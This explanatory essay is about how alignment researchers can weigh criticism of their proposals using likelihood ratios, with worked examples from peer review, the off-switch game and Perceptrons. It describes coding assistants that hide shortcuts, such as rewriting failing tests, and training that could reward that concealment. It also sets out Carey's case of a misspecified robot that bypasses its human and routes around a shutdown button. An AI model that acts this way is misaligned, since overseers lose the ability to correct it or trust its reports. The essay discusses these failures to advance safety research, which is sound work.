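# Which criticism of an alignment research proposal should change a researcher's plans

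## The question, and how to measure what a criticism tells you

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A proposal in this field combines a method or line of research with a reason to expect it to help. Some critics of a proposal point to a particular step and explain why it fails. Many others only give it a low score, refuse it a grant, or remark that the idea seems unpromising. The researcher has to decide how much each criticism should count and whether any of them is a reason to change plans.

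Here is an invented example. A researcher worries that AI coding assistants sometimes take shortcuts and hide them, for instance by rewriting a failing test so that it passes. The researcher proposes to hand each finished piece of work to a second copy of the same model, which lists every departure from what the user asked for, and then to train the assistant until the lists get shorter. Call this the second-reader proposal. In its first month it gets three reactions:

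- A commenter on a forum points out that the lists can get shorter in two ways. The assistant can take fewer shortcuts, or it can take shortcuts that the second copy fails to notice, and the training rewards both equally. The commenter suggests inspecting fifty pieces of work by hand after training and counting what the second copy left out.
- A senior researcher hears the idea over lunch, shrugs, says it doesn't seem promising and changes the subject.
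- Two research groups that rarely agree, one that proves theorems and one that runs experiments on large models, both write that the method will catch carelessness and miss deliberate concealment.

### What a proposal contains, and why opinion matters so much

Alignment is a broad field. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as including avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight. The projects AISI funded include an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, economists' work on the rules and incentives around deployed AI, and a training algorithm whose results should be easier to predict.

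Applicants to the same programme fill in a form, described in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, covering the problem, the solution, what is new about it and what the project will deliver. Assessors also look for how the findings could lead to some practical effect. For judging criticism, it helps to divide a proposal slightly differently, into a method, the assumptions the method needs, and an explanation of how success would reduce risk. In the second-reader proposal, the method is the checking and training loop. The main assumption is that a copy of the model will notice and report what the original hid. The explanation is that users will find out about hidden shortcuts before they rely on the work, even when the models are much more capable.

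Someone who invents a faster training algorithm can run it and time it, but an alignment method often has to work on systems that nobody has built yet, and researchers disagree about how much a success on today's models shows about later ones. The blog post *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* contrasts alignment with parts of machine learning that have an agreed number to improve, such as how well a model predicts text. It argues that without such a number, the field defers to a small group of "thought leaders", who don't all agree, and a project gets roughly one bit of feedback, which is whether people liked the paper.

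The post proposes building standard test cases, in which AI agents hunt for hidden problems in a model, and counting a new tool as progress if it helps them find more. One commenter strongly objected that the biggest scientific advances bring new concepts, which nobody can score against the old ones. The author replied that someone with a real insight should be able to solve a problem that no one else can. Both may be right, but neither point helps much when criticism arrives, because a new proposal usually has no such result behind it yet, so people rely on others' opinions instead.

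### How negative feedback arrives

Comments and conversation are informal channels for criticism. The formal channels, such as conferences and funders, reject most of what they receive. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 24.52% of 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications in its first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), unsuccessful applicants get no individual feedback, though shortlisted ones can work with an adviser on the full application. An application must also pass all five criteria, one of which concerns the team and its resources, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether the budget was the reason.

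Silence is even harder to interpret. In the comments under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, an applicant said they had emailed the fund, which supports work on risks to humanity's long-term future, twice in four months without a reply. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails. It had also put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of grants above its funding bar, because it was unsure how much money it would have. Some applicants waiting for an answer may therefore have had proposals the fund liked.

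By 2026 a good deal of feedback comes from AI reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, costing less than a dollar per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to overemphasise minor issues. ICML 2026 offered authors private AI feedback before the submission deadline, on about 4,500 papers. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that 35.4% of survey respondents with theoretical papers said the tool had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix.

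Other AI reviews are close to boilerplate. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 75,800 reviews from the ICLR 2026 conference, 21% of which a detection tool classified as AI-generated. They also ran AI reviewers on 60 of the papers. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. A question that fits any paper might still be worth answering, but it is very weak evidence that this particular paper is bad. The next step is to estimate how weak.

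### The likelihood ratio

Say that a proposal is good if pursuing it would in fact help to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. The likelihood ratio of a reaction is the probability of getting that reaction if the proposal is good, divided by the probability of getting it if the proposal is bad. Bayes' rule, in the form that *Introduction to Bayes' rule odds form* teaches, then gives the new odds that the proposal is good:

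odds after the reaction = odds before it × likelihood ratio

A ratio below 1 counts against the proposal, while a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing, however harsh the criticism sounds. Doctors use the same arithmetic to interpret test results, and *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a ratio of 1 as having "no diagnostic value".

Suppose the researcher who wrote the second-reader proposal gives it a 10% chance of being good, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the senior researcher says "unpromising" about 90% of bad proposals and 80% of good ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, so hearing "unpromising" lowers the chance from 10% to about 9%. In counts, 100 out of 1,000 such proposals are good and 900 are bad. The senior researcher dismisses 80 of the good ones and 810 of the bad ones, so 80 of the 890 dismissed proposals are good,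 which is about 9%.

Suppose the commenter's objection identifies a kind of flaw that critics find in 30% of bad proposals and 3% of good ones (a good proposal can have a flaw that its author later repairs). The ratio is 0.03/0.3, or 0.1. Of the same 1,000 proposals, critics find the flaw in 3 good ones and 270 bad ones, so the chance that this one is good drops to about 1%.

One objection from the flaw-finder should move the author far more than a dismissal from the senior researcher, even though the senior researcher is right more often. The senior researcher's dismissals are correct 91% of the time, and counting the rare approvals as well, the overall score is 830 right out of 1,000. The flaw-finder misses 70% of the bad proposals and would score only 367 out of 1,000 if finding no flaw counted as an endorsement. But someone who dismissed every proposal without reading it would be right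 900 times out of 1,000, and those dismissals would give the author no information.

Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of experimental tornado forecasts (Murphy later wrote a history of the episode). The forecasts looked extremely accurate, mostly because tornadoes are rare and "no tornado" is nearly always right. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives them 52% on a score that measures how well they separated tornado cases from the rest. So Finley had some skill, but accuracy was a poor measure of it.

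The critic who rejects nearly everything also has some skill, which shows mainly when they like a proposal. If the senior researcher had liked the second-reader proposal, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.1, or 2, and the chance would have risen from 10% to 18%.

### Some real numbers

The percentages above are made up, and an author will rarely know the true ones. Peer review is one of the few areas where anyone has collected similar figures. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reports that two committees, neither of which knew about the other, reviewed the same 882 papers and disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1% disagreement. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, compared with 85.1% when the first committee rejected it.

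If we use one committee's acceptance as a crude proxy for a good paper, the likelihood ratio of a rejection by the other committee is 0.506/0.851, or about 0.6. The first committee makes mistakes, which push the ratio towards 1 and make rejection look less informative than it is. But both committees could share a preference that has little to do with whether an idea works, in which case the ratio partly measures how fashionable the paper is. The figures are also five years old, though *The Review Lottery* (2026), which estimates the same kind of disagreement from public ICLR reviews, found no robust trend between 2017 and 2025.

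This is what the three ratios do to different starting points:

| Reaction | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 10% | From 30% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unpromising", from a critic who dismisses nearly everything (invented) | 0.89 | 9% | 28% | 47% |
| Rejection by a conference committee (from the NeurIPS 2021 figures) | 0.6 | 6% | 20% | 37% |
| A flaw ten times as common in bad proposals as in good ones (invented) | 0.1 | 1% | 4% | 9% |

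Rejections also have different causes. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers who had handled the disputed papers, 48% of the responses said the committees had split because the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A researcher whose paper is rejected does better to weigh each point in the reviews separately than to apply one ratio to the decision.

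Funding refusals without reasons don't allow that. Suppose a fund receives 800 applications and awards 60 grants, and that one proposal in ten is again good. If good proposals are three times as likely as bad ones to win a grant, the fund backs 15 of the 80 good ones and refuses the other 65, along with 675 bad ones. A refused proposal's chance of being good falls from 10% to just under 9%, about the same as after the shrug. Even a fund that never backed a bad proposal would have to refuse 20 good ones, so a refused proposal would still have a nearly 3% chance of being good.

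A researcher can combine several reactions by multiplying the starting odds by each reaction's likelihood ratio in turn, as the medical tutorial *Likelihood ratios* describes for a series of tests. On the invented figures, it takes about twenty shrugs to change the odds as much as one named flaw. That holds only if the twenty people reached their views separately, which is a big assumption in a small field where everyone talks to everyone.

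### Three features, and two questions

People commonly give three reasons for taking a criticism seriously, and each amounts to a claim about the likelihood ratio:

- It is a specific objection: it names a premise, step or result and explains what is wrong with it, so that the author can check. The forum comment is one.
- It comes from an engaged critic, someone who has studied the proposal closely enough to restate its argument correctly. Nothing in the example shows whether the senior researcher had.
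- It recurs among independent critics, whose errors aren't linked by shared assumptions, shared evidence or knowledge of each other's verdict. The two groups that rarely agree look like a case of this, although both may have read the forum comment first.

If these features are as useful as people think, criticism that has them should be much rarer for good proposals than for bad ones. The shrug lacks the first feature and may lack the second, but it could still be informative, because experienced researchers might recognise a bad idea before they can explain why it's bad. How often they are right is an empirical question.

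The likelihood ratio bears only on what the author should believe. Whether to stop, test or carry on also depends on the resources the work needs, what it would be worth if it succeeded, and what else the author could be doing. Someone who gives the second-reader proposal a 1% chance might still spend a week inspecting those fifty pieces of work by hand, while someone who gives it 9% might drop it for a better idea.

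## What it takes to name a specific flaw

If a specific objection is right, the damage it does depends on which part of the proposal is wrong. In the second-reader proposal, a bug in the training code is a flaw in the implementation, and the author can fix it and run the training again. An objection to the method would be that even flawless code wouldn't reduce hidden shortcuts, and an objection to the aim would be that reducing them wouldn't make anyone safer.

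| What the critic attacks | Example for the second-reader proposal | What it usually strikes | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false premise | The second copy misses the shortcuts, because it has the same blind spots as the first | Method | A different reader, or a narrower claim about the shortcuts it does notice |
| An invalid step | Shorter lists don't imply fewer shortcuts, since the training also rewards hiding them | Method | Evidence that hiding didn't increase, or a design that keeps the lists out of training |
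| A counterexample | The assistant rewrote a failing test and the list left it out | Method, if the author promised to catch everything; otherwise perhaps only the implementation | A weaker claim, or a change that deals with all cases of that kind |
| A missing step between result and benefit | The method works on short coding tasks, but nobody has argued that it would work on models able to fool the reader | Aim: the method can succeed and still not help | An argument or experiment that connects the two |
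| A failed experiment | After training, the lists are as long as before | Implementation, until someone rules out bugs and bad settings | A rerun, next to an easy case where the method ought to work |
| A simpler method that does as well | Keeping the tests where the assistant can't edit them stops the same rewriting | Method | A case that the simpler method misses |

The forum comment about the second-reader proposal criticizes an invalid step without disputing the aim. The author could accept the comment completely and still use the lists to inspect finished work, as long as nobody trains on them. The last row is unusual because the proposal may contain no mistake. An author who cares about the aim should be fairly pleased to learn of an easier way to reach it.

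*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) sorts the weaknesses that reviewers found in rejected machine-learning papers into insufficient evidence, contradictory evidence, novelty, clarity, related work and other. Novelty and clarity matter a lot to a conference, but an unoriginal, badly explained proposal can still work.

How carefully a critic argues is also a poor guide to whether the criticism concerns a detail or the proposal's whole aim. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) compared human reviews from the ICLR 2025 conference with reviews by language models. The models more often argued explicitly, with reasons and evidence, but the humans more often raised higher-level weaknesses, such as problems with how a paper frames its contribution.

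### Three tests

Before drafting a reply, the author can put three questions to any objection:

- Can it be checked?
- Would it apply equally to any other proposal?
- What would the author have to show to answer it?

Yang and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates a claim from the data behind it and from the warrant, the reason the data support the claim. This makes a criticism easier to check. "It won't scale" is only a claim, but "It won't scale, because the second copy missed most shortcuts once the files got long" adds data that the author can check by trying some long files. Reviewers often don't even identify the claim they dispute. Ou and colleagues asked annotators to mark passages in which a reviewer disputed something a paper claimed. The annotators marked 168 passages but could match only 120 to a particular claim.

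One way to test whether an objection applies to everything is to substitute another proposal's name. "How do you know this will work on smarter models?" still applies almost unchanged. If critics ask it equally often about good and bad proposals, its likelihood ratio is 1, so being asked it is no evidence of whether a proposal is good. The question may still point to a serious problem, and people sometimes argue that one problem defeats every proposal of a certain class (a general defeater). But such an objection can't help the author choose between two proposals in that class.

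The critic is the best person to ask what would count as an answer. The forum commenter had already said that the objection would lose most of its force if the inspection by hand showed that the lists left out very little. With a stated test, the author can also estimate how much work an answer would take. Another critic might want proof that no future model could ever deceive a copy of itself. No proposal could meet that standard, so the demand fails the swap as well.

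### The off-switch game

One objection from the alignment literature is worth following in full, because the proposal it targets is simple enough to calculate by hand and researchers have argued about it for nine years. The proposal starts from the worry that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

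*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed building a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. Such a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch, since a person who reaches for the switch probably knows something the robot doesn't.

In the game, the robot has an action in mind and three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or presses the switch. Both players want a good result for the human, but only the human knows whether the action would produce one. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4:

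- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a faultless human is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot gains 4 by deferring instead of acting, which is the loss it expects the human to prevent (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The theorem that free information never has negative expected value uses the same reasoning.

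Humans make mistakes, though. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*

At *e* = 0.4 this equals 2, the same as acting, so with a human who errs more often than that the robot does better to go ahead on its own. The threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action. In general, if the robot is confident to degree *p* that the action is good, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*). Deferring beats acting only when *e* is smaller than 1 − *p*. The more confident the robot is, the better the human has to be:

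| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5.5 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8.5 | Defer |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve. They found that

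gain from deferring = σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ² is the variance of its belief, which measures how unsure it is. The term *s* measures how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The part after the minus sign is the loss the robot would expect if switch-offs happened at random, as with lightning. The robot does better by deferring when it is unsure enough, and the human discerning enough, to outweigh that loss. In the paper's example of a case where deferring is worse, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

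In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Designing it to be more unsure of itself than that made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of possible actions.

### Carey's objection

All of this takes for granted that the robot's uncertainty is about right, and the paper left misspecified models to future work. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, went straight for that gap. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the off-switch game, which researchers now usually call assistance games. An incorrigible system is one that resists correction or shutdown.)

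The numbers above can illustrate the objection. The designers think the action has a 0.6 chance of being good, but a programming mistake gives the robot a prior, or starting probability, of 0.99. The human errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates a value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it bypasses the human. With the designers' probability of 0.6, acting is worth only 2 and deferring 5.5.

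Pressing the switch wouldn't change the robot's mind either. It starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the action is good. A press is 19 times as likely if the action is bad, so the odds fall to about 5 to 1, and the robot is still 84% sure that it was right. It concludes that the human has made a mistake.

This failure occurs only when the robot has misplaced confidence in the action and also allows for human error. If it is 99% sure of the action but believes that the human never errs, it still defers, because deferring is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8. A robot that works with real people needs to make some allowance for human error.

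Carey's own worked example uses a sign error in the robot's reward function and mentions a wrong prior only as an easy variation. The human is equally likely to be one of two types. A risky action is worth +2 to one type and −50 to the other, while a safe action is worth 1 to both. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus, so the robot values the risky action at +2 or +54 and takes it whatever the human says. In 5% of cases, the robot has this fault and the human is the type harmed by the risky action. These cases produce an average loss of 2.5 across all games, which is more than the other 95% of cases can make up. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

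Carey then tried the obvious repairs:

- Hard-wiring the robot to obey the button brings the value of the game up to 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route that avoids the button, it takes the route.
- With a large reward for shutting down, a healthy robot shuts down too and achieves nothing.
- Paying the robot just enough to make it indifferent to shutdown works if avoiding the button costs it a little, and fails if avoiding the button gains it a little.

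Carey concluded that a button of last resort should depend on one small module that people can verify, and that it shouldn't also require a correct prior, reward function and model of the world. Carey also thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the same framework.

The objection is that the method rests on a false premise. It doesn't imply that robots shouldn't defer to people, or that uncertainty about goals is useless. Anyone can check the arithmetic. To answer the objection, a researcher would have to show that robots would still defer under a realistic range of design errors, or that some simpler part of the system guarantees shutdown. It is less clear whether the objection would apply equally to any other proposal, and one of the main replies depended on that question.

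### The replies

That reply comes from a comment under the blog post *cirl corrigibility is fragile* by someone who had advised on it. The commenter called misspecification a real problem but pointed out that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. As far as the commenter knew, Hadfield-Menell and the others had never believed they had solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

The second point seems fair, given what the original paper left to future work. The first is weaker, because methods differ in how much has to go right for the off switch to work, and the commenter accepts that some are more fragile than others. In the off-switch game, the robot's willingness to stop depends on the same beliefs that have gone wrong, whereas a hard-wired button depends on fewer things. So Carey's objection distinguishes this proposal from some of its rivals, although a vaguer version ("what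 if there's a bug?") wouldn't.

Some of the original researchers had raised this problem a few months before Carey's paper. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out features that matter to the human. Extra features do much less harm, since they make the robot more obedient and it can still learn to perform well. The paper recommended that robots err on the side of obedience for now, and suggested ways to detect a bad model. In one, the robot obeys for a trial period, then uses its own judgement only if its model has predicted the human's orders well.

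Carey replied with the example of a robot whose model treats a better action and a worse one as the same. The robot watches the human repeatedly choose the better action, and its model still predicts every order perfectly, so the robot passes the trial and then takes the worse action forever.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described a debate about robots that sometimes overrule people, which Milli and colleagues considered a feature and Carey considered a bug. Hadfield-Menell later conceded much of the criticism. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he described assistance games as primarily an analytical tool, and said that building a system of that time as the solution to one wouldn't meaningfully reduce existential risk. A robot that lacks relevant features can end up "confidently wrong", so it should defer for a long initial period unless its designers have good reason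 to think they have captured what matters.

Carey also changed position. *Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, sets out four conditions under which a CIRL agent does shut down when it should. Two are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The list is more useful than a verdict of "incorrigible" because a designer can check which conditions hold.

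### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Other critics have since removed other premises. *cirl corrigibility is fragile* lets the game run for many rounds. Suppose one action is worth −1 and another +1, and the human responds to the first by telling the robot to switch off. With 99 rounds left, the robot does better to stay on and ask about the second action. This flaw is easy to repair by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that "switch off" can only mean that no other action is worth trying either.

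Private information is a harder problem. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes the human knows what the action is worth, but an advanced AI system may know a great deal that its users don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* models this and finds that even an AI assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it and still not learn what people prefer.

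The constructive work has also continued:

- *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to a Minecraft-like environment with about 10^400 possible goals. The game draws each goal from a distribution that the researchers choose in advance.
- Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give efficient algorithms with which a human and an assistant learn to work together over many rounds. In the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.
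- *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows the usual practice of assuming that both players know the prior.

The algorithms from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't need a prior, but they may not answer Carey, because the assistant sees the true reward after every round and a sign error in that signal could presumably mislead it in much the same way. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) assumes that both players know the prior, calls this unlikely in real applications, and leaves the effect of other priors to future work. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* (2026) still described deference as depending on how well calibrated the agent is. It also described a proposal by Thornley that avoids the issue by giving the agent no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about its goals.

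Carey's objection was therefore correct, and nobody has fully answered it. It gave researchers good reason to stop describing uncertainty as enough to keep an AI system under control, and to look for a shutdown mechanism that relies on fewer assumptions. It didn't justify abandoning assistance games, and the people who kept studying them learned quite a lot about when deference works.

### What *Perceptrons* proved and what it guessed

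Carey kept the conclusion close to the worked examples. Other critics sometimes present a hunch alongside a rigorous objection. The best-known case is *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book about an early kind of neural network.

A perceptron, in Minsky and Papert's sense, has many small detectors that each cover part of an image. The machine multiplies each detector's output by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts only the weights. Minsky and Papert proved that such machines need impractical resources for certain tasks. For example, telling whether the number of black points in an image is odd requires at least one single detector that covers the whole image.

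In the smallest case, there are two points, each with its own detector, and the machine should answer "yes" when exactly one point is black. The weights are *a* and *b*, and the threshold is *t*. When neither point is black, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0. When one point is black, the answer must be "yes", so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the machine wrongly answers "yes" when both points are black. Training can't fix this, because no choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer in all of these cases.

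This is an excellent specific objection, but it covers only machines with a single layer of trainable weights. People already knew in 1969 that a network with another layer in between could represent the same task, but nobody had a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert had no theorem on that question and didn't claim to. Near the end of the book, they called it an important research problem to "elucidate (or reject) our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile".

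In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers and adjusts each weight, could train multilayer networks on tasks of this kind. They wrote that Minsky and Papert's pessimism about multilayer learning had been misplaced. Minsky and Papert replied in the expanded 1988 edition of their book that backpropagation was only a form of hill climbing, which improves a solution step by step with no guarantee of finding the best one. They were right that there was no general guarantee, and their theorems from 1969 still hold, but multilayer networks trained this way became the basis of modern AI.

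Many people came to treat the book as proof that neural networks in general were a dead end. How much it contributed to the field's decline is disputed, since enthusiasm and funding were already falling before 1969. A researcher who read it carefully in 1970 had good reason to give up on single-layer machines for these tasks. The case against multilayer machines was only a hunch, held by two very able people who invited others to prove them wrong. Authors who receive a strong objection can make the same distinction by writing down exactly which systems the argument covers and listing the critic's other claims separately.

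### How often specific criticism is right, and how often it matters

The off-switch objection and the theorems in *Perceptrons* were both correct, but plenty of specific criticism is wrong, or correct but unimportant. The most careful measurement of this so far is in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and from three AI models.

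The scientists first judged whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 (better left out) to 2 (addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper). If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether the critic had given enough evidence. The table's last column gives the share of criticisms that were correct, rated 2 for significance and well supported. The scientists also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

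| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

Nearly all of the best human reviewers' criticisms were correct, but fewer than half passed on all three counts, and most of the rest failed on significance. The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best humans, but their correct criticisms tended to be more significant. They were limited to five points per paper, which may have favored important ones, whereas the human reviews averaged nearly nine. The models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better. Many of the AI reviewers' wrong criticisms came from gaps in their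 knowledge of a subfield's conventions or from losing track of material in long papers. An author can often spot both kinds of error quickly.

Importance is also harder to judge than correctness. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on its significance. If an author finds a criticism correct but trivial, a competent colleague may well think it is serious.

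Stricter standards give much lower figures. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho et al., 2026) collected about 23,000 criticisms of ICLR submissions, 62% written by humans and the rest by a language model. It counted a criticism as sound only if its premises were clearly right, and as substantive only if it cast real doubt on one of the paper's main claims. Of the criticisms, 45.0% weren't sound, 27.9% were sound but not substantive, and 27.1% were both sound and substantive. A language model assigned the labels, but it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

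Journals published all 82 papers that Kim and colleagues studied. Human reviewers had made roughly 25 specific criticisms of each paper on average, and at the rates in the table, perhaps ten of those were correct, significant and well supported. If nearly every good paper attracts objections like that, receiving some is almost no evidence that a proposal is bad. An objection has a low likelihood ratio when it applies to the method or the aim and the author has honestly tried to fix the problem and can't.

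## What an unexplained "seems unpromising" is worth

The senior researcher who said the second-reader proposal seemed unpromising didn't point to a faulty premise or step, so the author has nothing to check or repair. The researcher may have watched a dozen similar schemes fail without being able to say what they had in common, or may just have wanted to change the subject. How seriously to take the remark depends on how well experienced people can judge research before anyone has done it, and there is now some evidence on that.

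### What researchers mean by taste

Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) defines research taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Olah thinks taste is hard to develop because testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback only a few times a year. Most of the exercises replace that feedback with something faster but weaker. In one, a researcher lists ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. In another, the researcher watches what happens when other people try the same ideas.

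Neel Nanda, who works in the same area, defines taste more broadly, to cover every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd results to chase. Nanda compares taste to a neural network, which starts out bad and improves with data. It includes both gut feeling and explicit knowledge of the field, which can explain the gut feeling or override it. Tactical taste (is this experiment well designed?) improves fairly quickly because results arrive within hours or days, but strategic taste (is this project worth a year?) improves slowly. Nanda warns that people usually become confident in their intuitions long before those intuitions are right.

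"Seems unpromising" is a strategic judgement with the explicit part left out.

### The case for listening

People can know things they can't put into words, and a result from AI research illustrates this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of research ideas, each labelled only with which idea had done better in experiments. On 1,585 newer pairs, the trained model picked the better idea 77% of the time. When they instead trained it to write out its reasoning first, it was right 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

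This means that a judge who gives no reasons can be right much more often than chance. It doesn't prove that giving reasons makes judgement worse, since the reasoning came from GPT-4.1 before training, when it was close to guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs, and small models trained this way beat much larger models without that training. So the lack of a reason isn't enough to justify ignoring someone's view that a proposal seems unpromising.

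Most research ideas fail, so pessimists are usually right. As with the tornado forecasts, that doesn't make them informative, but they can still usefully remind a researcher of the failure rate. Someone who gives their own idea a 50% chance, when about one in ten similar ideas works out, should lower their estimate. They should make that correction once, not every time someone dismisses the idea without giving a reason.

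Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, offers the most interesting defence because scientific opinion had treated him badly. As a young man in Hungary, he developed a theory of adsorption, the collection of gases on solid surfaces. He proposed that a surface attracts gas molecules from some distance away, so the gas builds up in thick layers. Most chemists came to prefer Irving Langmuir's account, in which short-range electrical forces hold a layer one molecule thick. When Polanyi defended his theory in Berlin, Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber thought it ignored what physicists had learned about the structure of matter. He later wrote that he survived professionally "only by the skin of my teeth". In 1930 quantum mechanics provided a force of the kind his theory needed, but general acceptance took decades.

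Polanyi nevertheless argued in *Science* in 1963 that nobody could have avoided this. Scientists can't investigate every claim that contradicts what they believe, so they have to presume that most such claims are wrong, and they will sometimes reject a good one. He thought science couldn't do without this authority, though he called its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress". A Mars Hill Audio discussion of his views includes another of his examples, Max Planck's quantum theory, which took eleven years to win final acceptance.

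A year earlier Polanyi had described the sort of claim scientists need to be able to ignore. A letter in *Nature* gave figures showing that the gestation periods of various animals closely matched whole multiples of π. Polanyi thought no amount of such evidence would convince a modern biologist, and few people would want biologists to spend a month finding the error.

This is a good defence of how a community treats surprising claims, but it gives less guidance to the person making one. Polanyi didn't conclude that he should have abandoned his theory. His critics also had a specific objection, about the forces between atoms, which was reasonable in 1921 but turned out to be wrong. A journal or funder with a thousand proposals to read can be right to reject one that its author is right to keep working on.

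### When people can learn to trust their intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, and Gary Klein spent much of his showing how well firefighters decide under pressure. In 2009 they published a joint paper on where they disagreed, and found that they mostly didn't. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

- The environment has regular patterns, so that some cues reliably go with some outcomes.
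- The expert has had long practice at it, with feedback that is prompt and clear.

Firefighters and experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters don't. Kahneman and Klein also warned that intuition feels just as convincing to the expert when the conditions aren't met, so confidence isn't a good guide to accuracy.

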